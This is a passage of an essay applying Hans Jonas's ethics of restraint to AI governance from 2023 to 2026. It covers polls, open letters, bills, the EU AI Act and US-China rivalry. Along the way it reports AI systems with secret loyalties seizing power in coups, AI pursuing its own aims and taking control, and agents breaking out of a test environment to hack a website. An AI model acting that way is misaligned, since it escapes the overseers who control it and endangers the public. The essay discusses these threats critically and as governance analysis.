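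A democracy can also do a good deal to prevent extinction without caring about the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only present citizens, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. If $400 billion would reduce the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 330,000 of the roughly 330 million people in the United States, at about $1.2 million each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life saved.

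### A tyranny nobody could remove

Jonas wanted to protect genuine human life as well as survival, so his own rule about bad forecasts counts against tyranny if there is a serious forecast that the tyranny would become permanent.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian governments have rarely been overthrown from within, but have softened when a leader died and less zealous successors took over, especially if people could see that other countries lived better. Technology might remove both weaknesses. Longer lives would postpone the succession, genetic screening could help a party select obedient citizens, and a world government would leave no other countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. He put the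 chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He feared above all that exaggerated warnings of doom would persuade people to unite under such a government.

Advanced AI could remove another weakness, a ruler's dependence on other people. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. Machines might not have hesitated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, examine how a very small group, or even one person, could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think it could happen even in an established democracy, and they see three dangers:

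- A head of state or a company's leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader.
- The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, for instance in military robots that pass every security test and later seize power for them.
- A few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready for a coup.

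*AI-enabled coups* is mainly about how people might seize power, but the first danger it describes would also help them keep it. A dictator whose army and police consisted of machines would have little to fear from a mutiny or a general strike. In an online discussion of the report, one commenter added that people attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI with great power when they could not easily use other people to check it. If the AI had aims of its own, it might take control itself. A tyrant who promised to protect humanity from dangerous AI could therefore make that danger worse.

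Jonas's suggestion could still be right if other existential risks are high enough. Extinction and permanent tyranny are both irreversible, so his rule cannot settle the choice between them, just as it could not with the asteroids, and people have to compare probabilities. On Caplan's guesses, a world government would add about 25 percentage points of risk over a thousand years. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, such a government would have to reduce other existential risks by more than that to be worth having. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 6 for the coming century. If the risk stayed at that level for ten centuries, the total would be 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84 per cent, and even a dangerous world government might be the less risky choice.

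That result is unreliable because Ord's figure is a rough judgement about one century, he did not expect the risk to stay so high, and the calculation assumes that the government would remove most of the risk. East Germany and the Soviet biological weapons programme are reasons to doubt that assumption. But the example shows why the danger of permanent tyranny cannot settle the matter alone. Someone certain that humanity would otherwise perish could consistently prefer tyranny, since people under a tyrant have at least some chance of being free again.

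The argument does refute the idea that tyranny is the cautious choice. An autocracy with advanced AI would itself be a gamble with humanity's future, and people would have to take it before they knew how the ruler would behave. Reversible measures, such as a temporary ban, should therefore come first. Davidson and colleagues recommend several others: AI companies should audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties, and governments should buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier.

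### Restraint without a Leviathan

Political philosophers who write about AI have mostly looked for ways to limit it without concentrating power. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, comes closest to Jonas's subject. His *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) starts from the idea of using AI to force or nudge people to act in ways that protect the climate. The title refers to the all-powerful ruler in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Coeckelbergh thinks such a ruler looks like the only alternative to disaster if freedom just means being left alone. But he argues that people also need certain conditions, including a liveable planet and the help of others, to do anything worthwhile with their lives, so a limit on consumption can serve freedom.

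In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024), Mark Coeckelbergh argues that AI already weakens the conditions citizens need to agree on limits to technology. It can leave them with different information and unsure what to trust, while a few companies gain power over them. He wants the public to help shape technology from the start.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin identified the main danger in this richer idea of freedom in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). A ruler who claims to know what people need to be truly free can coerce them and call it liberation. The public participation that Coeckelbergh insists on protects against this, but it depends on the shared knowledge and trust that he says AI is destroying. Rebuilding them could take decades, and Jonas doubted there would be time.

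In "Power and AI" (2022), the Australian philosopher Seth Lazar separates three questions about any exercise of power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good results are relevant only to the first. The well-informed tyranny might have an excellent purpose and still fall short on the other two, because it follows no fair procedure and nobody has authorised it. The same is true of a company that restrains its own AI for good reasons. In "AGI and Democracy" (2024), Lazar and Alex Pascal asked whether democracies should even allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. On this view, the public may refuse a technology without first proving that it would be catastrophic.

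Lazar also thinks that those who govern with AI owe the public an explanation, because citizens cannot otherwise tell whether anyone is using power properly. Bostrom's glass and battery are a hard case for this duty, because explaining a ban on them would tell people how to make the weapon. Democracies have partly solved this problem for their intelligence services by letting a few elected members of parliament see the secrets. The members can then tell the public whether a ban is justified without revealing why. But voters have to take their word for it, and a government with something else to hide can claim that its secrets are too dangerous to share.

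The American political theorist Danielle Allen denies that a government may trade political rights for safety. In *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023), she argues that taking part in decisions is as essential to a good life as being free from interference, so justice never allows a government to sacrifice it for material benefits. She and several colleagues applied this to technology in "A Roadmap for Governing AI" (2024), where they argued that governments should invest in public goods and their own expertise as well as prevent harm. An earlier paper she co-wrote, "How AI Fails Us" (2021), criticised the attempt to build machines that replace human intelligence under the control of a few people, and recommended many different projects that help people work together.

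Spreading AI among many groups makes a coup harder, but it may worsen Bostrom's first type of vulnerability. If a system can help design a deadly virus, having more independent copies makes it more likely that a would-be mass murderer will find one without safeguards. Allen's principle can still hold if people distinguish sharing decisions about a technology from sharing the technology itself. Citizens can jointly control a laboratory that handles smallpox without each keeping a sample. For AI, that would mean accepting some central control over the most dangerous systems, with the public in charge of whoever exercises it.

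Citizens' assemblies are small because people can discuss a subject properly only in small groups. When President Macron invited the whole of France to a "great national debate" in 2019, people sent in far more comments than anyone could read with care. In "Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?" (2024), Landemore suggests that AI could translate, moderate and summarise such discussions so that millions could take part. Her *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) argues for replacing elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot. This would remove one cause of short-termism, because people who do not have to seek re-election have less reason to put off unpopular limits.

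An experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in *Science* in 2024, gives this hope some support. Their system read the opinions of small groups of people in Britain and drafted statements that each group might agree on. They named the system the Habermas Machine, after one of the founders of discourse ethics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

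But a statement that people like may still leave out the most important objection. A human mediator who does this misleads one group, whereas a biased system could skew thousands of discussions slightly in the same direction without anyone noticing. The citizens might also be discussing products made by the company that built the system. Organisers could reduce this danger by using systems from several independent suppliers and having people check a random sample of summaries against the original comments.

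## Who is asking for restraint on AI, 2023 to 2026

Jonas expected majorities to resist restraint and thought that well-informed rulers might impose it. With advanced AI, mostly the opposite has happened. Majorities in American polls have wanted slower development or stricter rules since 2023. The people who know most about the technology have kept building it, though some have asked governments to slow them down.

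Restraining AI is an easier test for democracy than restraining consumption, because only a few companies can build the most advanced systems and most voters would give up little at first. AI is also the sort of new and specific technology Jonas had in mind in 1987, when he proposed that nobody use certain inventions until a legislature had expressly permitted them.

### What people tell pollsters

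Three American polls asked about restraint in different ways. Gallup conducted one in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US-China rivalry. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of powerful technologies, commissioned another that autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most recent, by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

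| Poll | US adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop AI as fast as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

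The Gallup question is the best test of Jonas's premise because it mentions a drawback, though only the abstract one of slower progress. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban, and few people will object to waiting for proof of safety if they aren't told what they might miss. But AP-NORC's neutral question also found a clear majority, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

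In July 2023, 72 per cent of voters already preferred slowing AI down, and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up, according to a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation. British opinion is similar. In a survey of 3,513 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in 2025, 72 per cent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

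Public opinion matters less to politicians when it doesn't affect how people vote. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 hardly any mentioned AI. Even voters who cared about it had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. In August 2025 some in the industry, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI rules.

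AI had become more important to voters by the autumn of 2026, but largely because they were worried about their own jobs and bills. According to Fortune (2026), public opinion turned in February and March against the data centres that run AI. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who imagines driverless lorries on his motorway day and night. Jonas could say that such voters are trying to protect their wages and keep their bills down, as he always said they would, and that this happens to benefit later generations too.

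That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't explain everything people said. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim of the government, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

The polls are good evidence against Jonas's claim that present interests always lead voters to oppose restraint, but they don't show that voters would accept large sacrifices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a public that finds AI only modestly useful, as a cleverer form of Google search, while many of the people who build it fear that it could destroy humanity. Someone who uses AI to plan a holiday would lose almost nothing if the next model came three years late, but a patient who hopes that a future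 model will help find a cure might lose a great deal.

### Appeals to stop

The first widely known call for restraint came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signers, eventually more than 30,000 people, called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

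This resembles Jonas's rule, since it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. But the signers did not want a well-informed elite to decide. They wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". No major company paused.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many scientists in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the declaration did not commit them to any specific action. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, also signed it. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with him and Geoffrey Hinton, publicly disagreed. Bengio argued that when experts disagree this much and the stakes are this high, their disagreement is itself a reason to study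 the danger more. He also proposed an international network of laboratories to work on safe AI and on defences against dangerous AI.

Bengio's inference is more modest than Jonas's, because uncertainty leads him first to research and a temporary halt rather than a permanent prohibition. It also avoids a weakness in Jonas's argument, which requires people to decide in advance whether a forecast of ruin is serious or a fantasy. The research Bengio proposes is meant to find that out. He acknowledged that personal as well as scientific reasons make judgement difficult here. Companies stand to make enormous sums, and researchers find it painful to accept that work they thought beneficial might do great harm.

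The alarm of 2023 did not last. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes how people began using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world. Jonas would have expected this. The benefits arrived at once and the feared harm did not, so people had to weigh their fear against benefits they had come to like.

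In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second, stricter appeal. The signers asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. They wanted the ban to last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Hinton signed, as did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

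This appeal is the closest thing in the AI debate to what Jonas proposed in 1987. It would ban superintelligence until both scientists and the public supported lifting the ban. The signers did not say how to measure public support or who would enforce the ban. Jonas was more definite on the first point, since he gave the decision to a supermajority in the legislature.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches English and digital humanities in Cork, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Anyone who accepts both claims accepts a kind of guardianship by people nobody elected. The signers of 2025 rejected the first claim, since prohibiting superintelligence would be pointless if it were inevitable.

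### Jonas among writers on AI

None of these appeals refers to Jonas. Scholars who apply his work to AI have mostly used his ethics and not his politics. *AGI* (2023), a paper on AI in education, quotes his imperative of responsibility in a discussion of research ethics. This use is fair, but it turns the imperative into advice for individual researchers, whereas Jonas meant it for public policy.

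*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) combines Jonas with Derek Parfit to explain why humanity should avoid existential risks. It takes from Jonas the obligation to keep humanity going, and from Parfit the tools for thinking about it rigorously. Their ideas are harder to combine than this suggests, because Jonas's duty doesn't depend on how many people will live or how happy they will be. Jonas would also have objected to letting machines replace humanity. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), he discussed self-correcting machines such as the target-seeking torpedo, and argued that people had confused serving a purpose with having one. On that view, if humans died out and left intelligent machines running the world, nothing in it could take responsibility.

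In "Artificial Intelligence and the Imperative of Responsibility" (2023), the philosopher Shannon Vallor and her colleague Bhargavi Ganesh draw the more political conclusion that AI governance should be treated as a form of social care. Their proposal keeps Jonas's idea of responsibility as care and faces Burckhart's objection that citizens, unlike small children, should have a say in the care they receive.

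*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) is about regulation in general rather than Jonas, and public argument is central to it. Willem Fourie thinks that "responsible AI" has come to mean little more than reducing risks, and that the European Union's AI Act has no way to assess a system's benefits to society alongside its dangers. He wants policymakers to ask which freedoms and opportunities a system would create, and to settle this through structured debate that ends in an accountable decision. This is sensible for software that reads X-rays. It conflicts with Jonas only where a system might threaten humanity's existence, because he refused to weigh any benefit against that danger.

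### When the builders asked to slow down

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies asked for restraint themselves. Gardels (2026) describes what led to this in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. OpenAI was testing its most advanced model in a closed environment when 1,200 AI agents, acting together, broke out and hacked a site on the open web. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, then warned that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could catch up.

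According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei asked the leading companies to admit independent evaluators, who would have desks, access badges and company laptops to watch safety practices from the inside. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Amodei also wanted the American government to help companies coordinate a slowdown, first with other democracies and then with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea at least in principle, though other executives resented the suggestion that they could not keep their products safe themselves.

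In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier that year, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Jonas had said much the same of democratic procedures in an emergency, and Amodei's September plan follows Jonas's advice to avoid reaching that point. People can slow the technology down if parliaments cannot act quickly enough.

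Amodei also wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. People can check this forecast. It will have been wrong if companies carry on as before and no system has that ability by the autumn of 2027.

Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, thinks that admitting the danger makes the public more anxious. That is plausible, since people tend to worry when a manufacturer says it may lose control of its product. But AP-NORC polled people only after Amodei's essay, so its results cannot show how much of their worry he caused. Most Americans had already wanted AI development to slow down three years earlier. Even if Gardels is right, that doesn't mean company leaders should have kept quiet. Voters cannot consent to a risk that companies hide from them, and soothing them would have been a small noble lie.

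Whether people believe such a warning depends partly on who gives it. Jonas had hoped for experts whom nobody could suspect of self-interest. Coxon, who had left the industry, came closer to this than Amodei, whose company sells the technology he warned about. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

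The president responded within two days. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen, and said that whoever wins with AI wins. Two weeks later, 67 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that they disapproved of his handling of AI. So an elected leader with the power to impose restraint declined to do so, against the wishes of most voters and of several well-informed people in the industry. This is the opposite of the fault Jonas found in democracies, which was that they followed their voters too closely.

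Garekar thought Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, found experts worried that the chance to regulate was disappearing as the November elections approached. The escape from OpenAI's test, arguably one of the small disasters that Jonas hoped would teach people in time, persuaded several of the companies' leaders but not the president.

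### Pledges, bills and accords

Anthropic had already shown how difficult it is for one company to stop by itself. In 2023 it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. This may well be true, but every company can make the same argument, and a pledge can't restrain companies during a race if it lapses when their rivals continue.

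In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers numbered more than 1,000 within a week and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Amodei's position is consistent, since someone can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to stop together, but the critics object that nobody outside the company can tell it apart from an excuse.

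In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something like Jonas's prohibition. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits covers systems people already use. Jonas's plan had the same difficulty, since a definition broad enough to catch the danger early will also catch harmless things. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked again for a pause and a ban.

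On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, President Trump instead signed a set of voluntary commitments with the companies. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's name for AI of every kind. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord does not require a company to wait for anyone's permission to proceed, even if an auditor finds that it is taking a reckless risk.

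The European Union has a binding law but has delayed an important part of it. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to show that "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, meet certain standards before selling them. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Requiring proof before sale fits Jonas's thinking, though most of these systems can cause only harm that people can later correct. Under separate rules, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control, but they don't need a licence to build a new one.

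The same amendment banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs, effective 2 December 2026. European legislators can evidently ban a use of AI when the victims are alive and the harm is easy to see.

| | Default rule | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's proposal of 1987 | No irreversible technology | A supermajority of the legislature | Never adopted |
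| Superintelligence statement | No superintelligence | Scientists and the public together | An appeal without legal force |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence or listed precursors | Congress | A bill |
| White House accord | Companies may build, with outside auditors | The companies and the administration | Voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December |
| EU high-risk duties | Companies may sell after showing that they comply | EU legislators | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

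American states have gone further than Washington. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on advanced AI in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Some members of Congress tried to pass a provision barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. American lawmakers have responded to public worry in some places, but none of their laws is as strong as Jonas's rule.

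### Whether China restrains more

China is the obvious place to look for Jonas's alternative, because its government can stop an industry very quickly. In 2021 it limited children to three hours of online games a week. Its rule on generative AI looks, at first sight, like the one Jonas wanted, because it forbids some services until officials expressly permit them. Since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

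But the officials mainly check that a model upholds "core socialist values", as the rules require. Under a technical standard of 2024, companies test the model with a large bank of questions, including at least 500 that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those. Many of the forbidden subjects are political. The rules do not apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so a laboratory may build a far more dangerous model for its own use without registering it. The party has reversed the burden of proof to protect its rule, and stopping a model from criticising the leadership is a different problem from keeping it under human control.

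Chinese officials take AI's risks seriously, at least in their public statements. A committee under the internet regulator published a framework in September 2025 that discusses loss of human control, but companies are not required to follow it. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks.

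Meanwhile the Chinese government is pushing AI into ordinary life. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. President Xi also presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI. With Beijing's encouragement, Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of many of their best models. This is one of the few irreversible steps in AI development, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

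Xi may face less pressure to slow AI down than an American president. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and people in a dictatorship have reason to be careful with pollsters. Even so, the contrast counts against the expectation that an autocracy will restrain an unwilling public. As with pollution, an autocracy will impose restraint only if its ruler wants it, and China's leaders want AI.

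### What rivalry does to both

The governments in Washington and Beijing each fear what the other would do with a lead in AI. This gives both a reason to go ahead that has little to do with how they took power. Trump gave this fear as his reason for refusing a slowdown. Amodei, who wanted one, also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and he argued for continued limits on selling China advanced chips.

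Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries race, 8 per cent if only one races and 2 per cent if both slow down. A government that slows down alone cuts the risk by 2 percentage points but gives its rival the lead, so it will do this only if it considers losing the lead less than 2 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. Once both have slowed down, a government that starts racing again gains the lead but raises the risk by 6 points, so it will be tempted only if it considers the lead worth more than 6 per cent as much as avoiding the catastrophe. A government that values the lead at between 2 and 6 per cent will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise it will race.

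This calculation does not depend on elections. A wise and well-meaning tyrant who valued the lead at 4 per cent would also race against a rival he distrusted, and by his own values he would be right to. Jonas had noticed that the arms race drove the Soviet Union to expand its industry, but he did not consider that the well-informed tyranny he had in mind would face the same pressure unless it ruled the world.

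The type of government affects trust. A dictatorship can more easily break an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, while a democracy's next president may abandon it openly. AI makes both problems worse. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) compare AI with nuclear weapons and point out that AI's capabilities are hard to measure, change quickly, and are tied to economic as well as military power. Inspectors can count missiles, but two copies of the same software may differ greatly in capability after a few weeks of further training.

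Measures that slow one side can also make agreement harder. Castillo and Chan report that China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* also dismissed it. American limits on chip sales hold back Chinese developers, but Beijing has no reason to regard them as a shared sacrifice. Chinese officials would understandably suspect a warning about AI that comes with a plan for keeping China behind.

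After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups it created. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

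A channel of this kind doesn't forbid anything, but it could help governments in the middle range of the example, which would slow down if they knew more about what the other was doing. As of 17 November the talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.
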